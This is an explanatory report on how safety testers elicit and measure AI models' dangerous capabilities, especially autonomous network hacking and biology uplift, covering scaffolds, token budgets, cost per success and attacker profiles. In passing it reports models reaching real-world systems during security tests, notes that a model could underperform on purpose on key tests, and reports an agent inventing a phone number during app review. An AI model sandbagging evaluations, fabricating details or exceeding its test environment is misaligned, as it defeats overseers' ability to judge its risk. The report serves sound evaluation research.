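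The unequal effort often doesn't matter for a decision about danger. If the threshold is 0.4, both models are over it, whichever is better. But if the second model scores 0.3, the effort does matter, because three more weeks might have taken it over the threshold. Giving every model the same scaffold doesn't remove that doubt. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that a comparable set-up doesn't guarantee full elicitation, and early results at METR suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 did better with one of METR's two scaffolds and GPT-5 with the other. A tester needs a common set-up to rank models and a separate search on each model to judge its safety.

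### Unknown scaffolds

METR's stopping rule covers known methods, but the best scaffold for a model may not exist yet. In February 2026 METR published some evidence on how much this matters. It used its time-horizon tasks to compare its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding programs that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Neither program clearly did better, though software developers often suspect that METR's scaffolds hold models back by comparison. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat its scaffold for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, about even odds, and Codex beat its scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the estimate.

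If years of commercial engineering add so little, the next scaffold may not add much either. This is mildly reassuring for these two models on software tasks, but it is weaker evidence about scaffolds in general, because the companies designed both programs for a user who checks in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering further help when no user was present. The buffer overflow example also shows that a scaffold built for one kind of attack can make a huge difference where general-purpose ones do not.

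Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might depend less on scaffolds, which would shrink the problem, but they called this very uncertain. Later evidence does not suggest that the problem is shrinking. Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, but the results did not support this. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually get further with large budgets, so a fixed budget can understate their capabilities by more than it does for older models.

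### Two kinds of bound

Elicitation could also go too far. Testers may have expert staff, special versions of the model and large budgets, so they may reach scores that no real attacker could. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, bases a method on this objection and distinguishes two purposes that elicitation can serve.

The first is to bound what human adversaries could get from a model, which Redwood calls human-bounding elicitation. A team of testers stands in for the attackers, and the developer argues that the team is at least as capable as the real attackers. If so, the team's best score is an upper bound on what those attackers could achieve, though it is still only a lower bound on C(M) for everyone. Suppose a team with more skill, more time and better tools than the attackers gets the model to complete an attack in 10%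 of attempts. Because of those advantages, the attackers should do no better than 10%.

Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse the model and are probably each more skilled. Both groups can use whatever methods the wider community publishes, so the developer has to compare their labour and skill, which is difficult but fairly well defined. The bound fails against an actor who outmatches the team, such as a state's intelligence service.

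Too much help, however, makes the upper bound loose. If only experts can get the model to complete an attack, a high score is poor evidence that amateurs could. Under METR's guidelines, the prompt should include advice that would help on every task, such as an explanation of how the tools work, but not hints that apply only to one task. If the model fails because it lacked such a hint, the failure counts as real. A tester who gave the hint would be solving part of the problem and crediting the model.

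Redwood's second purpose, which it calls generalization-bounding elicitation, is to put an upper bound on what the model might do by itself if something in use triggers dangerous behaviour that the tests did not. The testers have no attacker whose skill they can match, so they need a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously in the test as the real one would in use.

One way to find an upper bound on a model's ability is to prompt a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to follow instructions without refusing. The bound holds only if the developer has listed the ways the model might fall short of its ability, such as reluctance to do harm, helpful-only training has removed most of them, and the developer has good reason to think the rest unlikely. It is plausible that the training removes habits the model would also have shown during that training.

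The alternative is to train the model on the dangerous task itself. This works only if whatever holds the model back in the test also holds it back on the training tasks, and if training penalises that limitation and succeeds in removing it. A model that underperforms on purpose could defeat either approach by doing so only on the few tests that matter most.

Redwood's author worries at least as much about ordinary failures. Developers often train a model on human demonstrations, but the model's best strategy may be one that no person would use. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. A model trained to work as people do might perform worse, so training on human demonstrations can unintentionally impose a human-like limit.

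Both kinds of bound also depend on the model and its surroundings staying fixed. To cover a longer period, the developer would need testers as capable as the whole machine learning research community, and no such team exists. Redwood recommends forecasting improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. That works for a model on secure servers, where the developer can still act on a bad result, but a developer who has published the weights has only the forecast and the safety margin to rely on.

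### What evaluations cannot establish

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations can support the conclusions developers draw from them. They accept that evaluations establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities, but not upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything a model can do. A model might even pick up a missing skill during a task. One that narrowly fails every component of an attack could look safe and still learn enough from its context to carry out the whole attack.

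Barnett and Thiergart, like Redwood, consider misuse the easier case, since testers need only outperform the attackers. They think this is possible in principle if testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as further training or a model without safety training. But these advantages last only while the weights are secure, and Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined states could already steal the weights. Outsiders also can't easily judge how good a state would be at elicitation, because states keep this secret. Barnett and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that current evaluations did not meet the standard even for misuse.

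They see no way to meet it for a model acting on its own, because the model may be better at using its abilities than the testers are at finding them. Training can't always solve this, since nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

Developers could answer by acting on early signs, long before a model is dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart reply that this assumes a large enough gap between the early signs and the dangerous ability. The two might appear together, or a better elicitation method might reveal both at once. The same criticism applies to METR's low thresholds, although a threshold set far below the danger leaves more room for error.

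Barnett and Thiergart are right that no number of failures proves that C(M) is below a threshold. Redwood's author does not really dispute this and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". The two sides disagree about how much confidence is enough. A determined search that finds nothing makes a hidden ability less likely, especially if different teams using different methods all stop at about the same level. It is much better evidence than one run with a basic scaffold. But it is doubtful that such a search can bring the estimated risk down to 1%, or whatever figure the stakes require, and testers have little record of past predictions to go on.

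METR's tests failed to find the upper limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities, yet METR still concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this conclusion on the model's place on the existing trend, some mistakes of judgement it had seen the model make, and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. This is a sensible way to reach a best guess, but it would not have warned METR of a sudden break in the trend that its tasks were too easy to reveal.

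## The case for testing under an attacker's real conditions

An unlimited search estimates what the best-equipped user in the world could get from a model. Most people who might misuse one have far less money, skill and time. They may also have to get past the model's safeguards, and the networks they attack may have staff who detect them and shut them out. The case for realism is that a model is only as dangerous as what people can actually do with it, so testers should copy the conditions those people would work under.

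Who can carry out an attack affects which precautions make sense. If an attack needs a copy of the weights and a team of specialists, the developer should worry most about theft by states. If an amateur could do it from an ordinary account, the developer needs refusals, identity checks and monitoring. A single maximum score doesn't distinguish these cases, so a developer who relies on it may prepare for attacks that almost nobody can carry out and neglect easier ones within reach of thousands of people.

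An attacker's real conditions can be less restrictive than a tester's. A tester may cut the network off from the internet and leave the model to work alone, while a real attacker can look things up, buy a stolen password and step in when the model gets stuck.

### Each attacker has a different maximum

Let Eₐ be the set of interfaces that a particular actor a could build and use. The most that this actor could get from model M is

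Cₐ(M) = max S(M, I), taken over all I in Eₐ.

Eₐ is a subset of E, so Cₐ(M) ≤ C(M). Eₐ depends on more than the actor's money. A scaffold that costs almost nothing to run is still outside Eₐ if the actor can't write it and doesn't know where to find it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorted attackers into three classes in a 2024 assessment. The top class is highly capable states, which have ample resources and are very skilled in both AI and hacking. The second is other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised crime groups, which are skilled at hacking but have some limits on resources. The third is less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists, whom the NCSC rates as novices. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the NCSC later judged that only highly capable states could build their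 own offensive models and everyone else would use off-the-shelf ones.

Suppose there are three ways to use a model against the same network. With a chat window, where a person types in each command the model suggests, 2% of attempts succeed. With an attack program that criminals trade, 30% succeed. With a private scaffold that took specialists months to write, 70% succeed. If a novice can use only the first, a criminal group the first two and a state all three, then Cₐ(M) is 0.02 for the novice, 0.3 for the group and 0.7 for the state. A tester who reports only 0.7 is right about the state but overstates the novice's chances by a factor of 35. If someone then leaks the private scaffold in a form that a novice can run, all three figures become 0.7, although the model hasn't changed.

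In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were using hacking frameworks that security testers had designed for their own work, together with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent framework. So the classes overlap in practice, and a tester can learn a good deal about Eₐ from what attackers run.

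Attackers also have different goals. A spy may need to stay hidden in a network for months, while an extortionist expects the victim to find out eventually. An easily detected method that works for the extortionist may be useless to the spy, even though the spy has more money and better tools. A realistic test therefore has to specify a goal and a defender as well as a budget.

The risk a model adds also depends on what the actor could do without it. Researchers call the added ability uplift. A state whose hackers already succeed 65% of the time gains only five percentage points from a set-up that succeeds 70% of the time, though it might gain a lot by running many more attacks at once. A novice may start near zero and have more to gain, which is why much of the research on uplift concerns novices.

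### Cost per success

Money is the easiest of these limits to measure. AISI and Irregular use cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is c/p. An attack that costs $60 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time therefore costs $300 per success. An attacker who can keep trying would do better with one that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds only 10% of the time, because it costs $200 per success.

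Both could come from the same model with different spending caps. For simplicity, every attempt in the invented figures below spends its whole cap.

| Cap per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $500 | $500 |
| $20 | 10 | $2,000 | $200 |
| $60 | 20 | $6,000 | $300 |
| $100 | 22 | $10,000 | $455 |

At the lowest cap, nearly every attempt stops before making much progress, so the rare success is expensive. Raising the cap lowers the average cost per success as long as each extra success costs less than the current average. Going from $5 to $20 costs $1,500 more and brings nine more successes, at about $167 each, so the average falls. Going from $20 to $60 brings ten more at $400 each, so the average rises. AISI explains that at high budgets the extra money mostly prolongs runs in which the model has already made a fatal error, gone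 down a fruitless path or met a problem it can't solve. On difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success fell and then rose as the cap increased.

An attacker who knew the curve would choose the cap at its lowest point, so a tester who measures at only one cap will usually overstate what an attack costs. AISI suggests that evaluators also use this point to choose their own budget. That budget works for estimating an attacker's costs but can miss much of what the model can do. In the table, the success rate is 10% at the cheapest point and 22% at the highest cap. A state that wants one particular network would pay $455 instead of $200 to get the higher success rate.

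The basic formula also leaves out how defenders respond. An attacker who fails may lose an account or alert the target. If each failure adds d dollars in costs, the cost per success becomes c/p + d(1 − p)/p. That is 200 + 9d with the $20 cap and 300 + 4d with the $60 cap, so the longer attempt is cheaper per success when each failure adds more than $20. If a single failure would end the whole attack, the attacker should choose the set-up most likely to work the first time.

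In a joint study by AISI and Irregular, AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns averaged from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. These were separate tasks, and attacking a whole network takes longer.

### Zero Energy

The main recent test on a whole network is Zero Energy, a simulated company network for which AISI published results in December 2026. Unlike earlier ranges such as The Last Ones, it has no weak route planted for the model to find, and its security controls are stronger. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

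| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared passing a test with making one when it contrasted those five hours with the five months spent building the test.

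When every run succeeds, the cost per success is the average cost of a run. AISI's median of $168 is a fair estimate of that average, though a few expensive runs could push it higher. Twelve successes don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. Even at that rate, the cost per success would be only around $215. These figures cover only use of the model, not anything else an attacker might have to pay for.

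Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. This affects who could use them. If a model needs only a general goal, the user needs much less skill, and the interfaces available to a novice become more like an expert's. Access to the model then matters more than knowledge of hacking.

### How Zero Energy differed from a real attack

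AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result overstates what someone with an ordinary account could do, since they would first have to get around refusals and monitoring. This doesn't apply to someone who has stolen the weights, or to the approved security users to whom OpenAI plans to give a more permissive version.

The range had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the result is also too high for a well-staffed company. It may be too high by a lot, since staff would have most of a day to notice a median run of 15.4 hours. Breaking in and staying hidden seem to be rather different abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52%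 in evading detection. The NCSC likewise found that the frameworks attackers now use are noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that later ones might not be.

Deducting a fixed amount from a model's score because the test range has no defenders would be a mistake. A model has no reason to avoid detection when nobody is watching, and it might behave differently if the tester told it about defenders, just as AlphaStar needed retraining to play well under a new limit. Many organisations also have nobody watching for attacks at night, so a range without defenders is fairly realistic for them.

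A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The result is therefore too high for an attacker starting from outside, who would first have to gain that foothold, and about right for one who already has it. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version.

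Other differences made the task harder or had mixed effects. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have, and this lowered their results. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that this leaves an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate. AISI calls its results a floor because it thinks the models can probably do more than the test could show.

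These differences can't be combined into one corrected score, because their importance depends on the attacker. For a state with stolen weights and a foothold, the lack of a security team in AISI's tests is the main reason to expect less success than the models had there. A novice with an ordinary account would also have to get past the safeguards and gain initial access. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence than the other models' successes, because AISI acknowledges that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

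AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating. OpenAI gives this rating to models that can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and also to models that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is evidence about the second ability, while Irregular's tests on real software and devices, with no planted flaws, bear more on the first. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 34, but none in the hardest group, and Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Even these tests departed from real conditions in places. In one case, the test set-up had switched off a browser protection that an attacker would normally also have to defeat. The Zero Energy and Irregular results are compatible, but "hardened" clearly covers a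 wide range of targets.

### Novices with a model

In Zero Energy the model worked alone. But when a model helps a novice with laboratory work, the novice has to ask useful questions, recognise bad answers and do the work by hand.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training and some training in using AI, but no protocols and no help from other people. They could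 try each task as often as they liked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the estimate of the models' effect is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters.

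The partial results were somewhat better for the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the data. On a typical task, the estimated success rate with models was about 1.4 times the rate without them, but the interval was again wide and included the possibility of no benefit. A modest benefit seems most likely.

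The result was very different for work at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The gap between the two studies suggests that handling equipment and materials is a large obstacle that a written test leaves out, although the studies also differed in their tasks and participants.

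Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. Many novices could have done better by relying more on the model, but they didn't. So Cₐ(M) can overstate what a novice achieves if a tester includes in Eₐ everything the novice could obtain. A realistic test has to let people choose how to use the model.

Skill also seems to matter in hacking. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, but less-skilled teams did worse with them. The teams that used AI may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

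AISI commissioned such a trial from RAND. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. They struggled even with AI, and RAND found no statistically significant uplift. But *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in June 2026, concluded that the AI available by April had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely accessible, even to people with no special expertise.

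The first result was therefore out of date within about three months of the trial's end, probably because an agent carries out the steps itself, so a person no longer has to work through the interface. Laboratory work still requires a person to do the physical steps, so the biology result may stay current for longer, but it too describes models from mid-2025.

### Open-world evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly for realistic testing, on the grounds that ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do. Developers can train on any task precise enough to score automatically, so a high score may not carry over to messier work. A low score may come from what METR calls a spurious failure, such as getting stuck at a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to block bots).

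One proposal is to supplement benchmarks with open-world evaluations, which use a few long tasks in real settings. It classifies evaluations by whether they use live services, take days or weeks of human effort, involve only a few tasks, let people help the agent past incidental obstacles, and rely on close reading of the logs instead of a single score. A test doesn't need all five features to count as open-world.

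For their first test, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides programming the app, it had to handle signing, a privacy policy, and Apple's forms and review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The logs showed that it had invented a phone number for the review process, which a pass/fail score would not have revealed.

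The run cost about $1,000. Building the app took $25 of that, and the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A cost per success calculated from this run would greatly overstate what the task would cost someone who had read the logs and checked less often. The cost of the first successful attack of a new kind could be misleading in the same way.

Open-world evaluations copy the real environment, but they don't necessarily copy a particular attacker. Kapoor and colleagues allow human help because they want to find the most an agent can achieve. This help can also be realistic when testing a dangerous capability, since a criminal can solve a CAPTCHA for the agent. The main disadvantages are that other groups can't easily repeat the tests and that a handful of runs is too few to rank models or measure reliability.

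Most dangerous capabilities also can't be tested this way, because the test would be an attack on somebody. One exception is when testers use their own systems. For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI staff spent two weeks using models to look for errors in AISI's cloud systems. Irregular offers another partial solution by using real software and devices and reporting the flaws to those responsible. Neither approach includes a real company's security team defending against the attack, so simulated networks with live defenders are probably the closest testers can get to real conditions for a full attack.

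### Objections to realism

Testers don't really know what resources attackers have, because states keep their methods secret and criminals don't disclose their budgets. This is a serious problem when a result is close to a threshold, but results often aren't. If Zero Energy had cost ten times as much, a run would still have cost $1,680, which an organised criminal group could easily afford. Where the guess does matter, testers can use several attacker profiles and give the strongest one more resources than they think likely. They should leave a wide margin, because AISI expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer than it did.

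Prices also fall. The median cost of solving Zero Energy dropped by 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. If an attack costs $10,000 today and a typical criminal would spend $1,000, a tenfold fall in price makes it affordable. Testers can partly deal with this by repeating the test and by reporting tokens and hours as well as dollars, so that others can recalculate the cost later. But neither helps much once a developer has published the weights.

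A test with safeguards on can also give false reassurance. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an 83% chance of at least one success in 20 tries. This shows why a high refusal rate isn't enough, but it doesn't estimate the actual risk, because real attempts aren't independent, a whole attack needs many answers, and the developer may close the account first. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse, despite the safeguards.

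Testers should evaluate models both with and without safeguards. The result with safeguards applies to ordinary users while the safeguards hold, and the result without them applies to anyone who gets past them or has the weights. Testers should also run evaluations with and without defenders. The differences in scores show how much protection each measure provides, which a developer can't learn from an unlimited test alone.

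Testing under an attacker's real conditions is least useful when the danger comes from a developer's own use of a model. A company can run an unreleased model with a huge budget, expert staff and access to its internal systems, so an outside attacker's limits on money and skill don't apply. The danger also doesn't depend on anyone intending an attack. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, while undergoing security tests, models from four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reached real-world systems, mostly by basic means.

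A defender of realism can answer that testers should then copy the developer's conditions, since the company can look up its own budgets, permissions and monitoring. OpenAI, for example, monitors everything its models do in internal use, including their written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation beforehand that can block such use. A realistic test would include that monitoring and check whether it works. But the budget and tools would be close to the most that anyone could provide, so for internal use a realistic test is almost the same as a search for the model's maximum capability.

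## How far action and token budgets change results

The action or token budget is the easiest part of an evaluation interface to vary, because the tester only has to let the model run for longer. When several groups raised the budget on fixed sets of tasks, results on some tasks didn't change, but on others models solved problems that a tester using an ordinary budget would have concluded they couldn't solve.

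### From single runs to a curve

A tester doesn't need a separate experiment for each budget. McFadyen and colleagues run every attempt up to a high cap and note how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. For run i, let κᵢ be that number. At a budget of t tokens, the run counts as

sᵢ(t) = 1 if the run succeeded and κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The average of sᵢ(t) over all the runs is the success rate at budget t. Plotting it for every t gives a success-by-budget curve.

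The same method works for an action budget. In the password example, model M succeeded in eight of ten runs with a cap of 200 commands. If those successes came at commands 42, 48, 55, 58, 61, 66, 90 and 140, the curve is as follows:

| Cap on commands | 20 | 50 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Ten runs therefore give a score for every cap up to 200. This assumes that M would behave the same way under a lower cap, which is reasonable only if M isn't told the cap. If the tester told M that it had 20 commands, it might start with a list of common passwords, as model N does, and score above the zero in the table. The curve also can't fall, because a success counts at every larger budget. It would not show, for example, that a model given more time had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

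To decide whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues look at its last doubling. If y(t) is the success rate in percentage points, they calculate

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

which is the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if it kept improving at the same rate. They treat anything below one point as a plateau. M's success rate rises from 70% to 80% over the last doubling, so g is about 33 and M would probably do better with 400 commands. But that conclusion depends entirely on the run that succeeded at command 140. Without it the curve would be flat from command 90 onwards, so a tester needs far more than ten runs to tell a plateau from bad luck.

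Many of the curves in this research are roughly log-linear, meaning each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. A hypothetical model, for example, might gain five points with each doubling.

| Tokens per attempt | 1M | 2M | 4M | 8M | 16M | 32M | 64M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% |

The first five points of improvement took one million extra tokens, and the last five took 32 million. Going from 32 to 33 million tokens adds only about 0.2 points, so a tester who raised the budget in small steps could easily think the model had stopped improving. The pattern can't continue forever because the success rate can't exceed 100%, but this model is still far below that at 64 million tokens.

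### Hacking tasks

AISI and Irregular found similar curves when they ran their private cyber tests with the large budgets described earlier. Models released in November 2025 made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Models released before then also improved with more budget, but by less.

About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. This small share matters a lot for a safety claim, because a developer who argues that a model can't carry out certain attacks relies on the hardest tasks in the set. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded failures on these tasks.

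AISI warns that the samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it can't say exactly how much of the improvement came from the scaffolds and how much from the models. But the older and newer models used the same type of scaffold, so the difference between them probably comes from the models.

Budgets also matter on longer attacks. The Last Ones is a cyber range in which the model must complete 32 steps, from first exploring a simulated company network to taking it over. Nobody defends the network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose log-linearly with the token budget, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

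The 59% seems to be a relative gain. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens and 16 at 100 million, an increase of roughly that size. Each doubling of the budget therefore added nearly two steps on average. At that rate, Opus 4.6 would have needed nearly 400 times the 100-million-token budget to finish the other 16 steps. This is only a rough estimate because some steps are much harder than others.

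In April 2026 a better model, Claude Mythos Preview, became the first to complete the whole range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and was still improving at the cap of 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed the range in six of ten attempts. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the earlier version had never completed, in three of ten attempts.

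Raising the token budget takes money but no skill. AISI notes that the gains on The Last Ones required no particular technical sophistication from the operator, and McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 per attempt for the range. A novice may be unable to get a private scaffold but can still buy an extra 90 million tokens. An attacker's lack of skill is therefore not enough reason to use a small token budget in a test meant to imitate that attacker.

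### Seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether larger budgets also help outside hacking. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in mathematics, software, medicine and expert knowledge. They also included existing results from The Last Ones and from 71 of AISI's shorter hacking tasks. Some of these results covered other models.

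The researchers combined three simple techniques: raising the token budget to between 5 and 30 million per attempt on the five new benchmarks, using context compaction so that long sessions could continue, and letting the model submit answers repeatedly. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on its answers and five without.

The table gives the average gain from raising each benchmark's usual budget. Where usual budgets vary, the gain is measured from the largest. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

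| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

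TerminalBench scores rose almost as steeply with budget as FrontierMath scores did, but the budget increased by only 37%, so the raw gain was about as small as on SWE-Bench Pro. All six models were still improving when they reached the cap. TerminalBench's time limits run from ten minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes, and McFadyen and colleagues used the token equivalent of the longest limit as their baseline. The measured gain of 1.3 points therefore probably understates what a tester would gain by dropping the usual limit on most tasks.

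On HealthBench, by contrast, the score hardly moved when the budget rose more than 600-fold. SWE-Bench Pro also looks nearly flat, though its budget less than doubled. AISI noted earlier that METR had found a similar pattern on some software tasks, so the steep gains from larger budgets in hacking don't extend to all computer tasks.

The average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are quite uncertain, because the reported spread on each is nearly as large as the average and the FrontierMath set contained only 12 problems. Results on the hacking tasks were more consistent, with all ten models still improving at 50 million tokens.

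### Telling the model whether it is right

Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five new benchmarks, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam, repeated submission added 9.3 points when the feedback confirmed only that the answer had been saved, and 25.2 points when it showed whether the answer was right.

A model that is told its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. Without that feedback, it tends to repeat the same answer. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run early when a separate model classified at least three answers in a row as equivalent, and on the exam 98% of the runs without feedback ended this way. Feedback seems to have kept the search going rather than shortened it, since successful runs with feedback used slightly more answers than successful runs without it.

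Even the 9.3-point figure is too high, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, and a user without an answer key wouldn't know which one to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer of the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

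Whether a tester should provide feedback depends on whether an attacker would have it. Hackers usually do, because they can see whether a stolen password works or an exploit gives them control of the machine. McFadyen and colleagues consider this kind of feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the answer, as with running code or a formal proof. Somebody who asks a model to plan a laboratory procedure has no such check and may wait weeks to find out that a step was wrong. A written biology test with feedback on whether the model's answers were right would therefore exaggerate the help such a person could get.

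Failures can also hurt a real attacker, whereas the models in these tests could keep submitting answers without penalty. A test against a defended network should count some of those failures against the model.

Feedback from the tester matters less when the model can check its own work. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where models could run code, McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect of feedback on eventual success. The effect was significant but small on SWE-Bench Pro, where repeated submission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. This fits AISI's view that extra compute helps most where agents can verify their own work and barely helps where feedback is missing or late, as reported in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

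### Attack and defence

If larger budgets helped attackers more than defenders, a test of attack alone would miss part of the danger, because raising both sides' budgets would favour the attacker. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) looked for such a difference. They tested attack with Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, and defence with 31 questions about two simulated break-ins, which the models had to investigate by searching security logs.

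Most attempts had a spending cap of $2.10. Kassianik and colleagues later counted only the successes that had cost $0.80 or less. Because the models didn't know about the cap, this count is a fair estimate of what they would have achieved with a cap of $0.80.

| Model | Attack at $0.80 | Attack at $2.10 | Defence at $0.80 | Defence at $2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
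| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attack improves with budget but defence does not improve in the same way. They suggest that extra money in an attack lets the model explore more and gives it more chances to recover from a false start. In an investigation, the money often pays for more searches after the model has already missed the crucial evidence.

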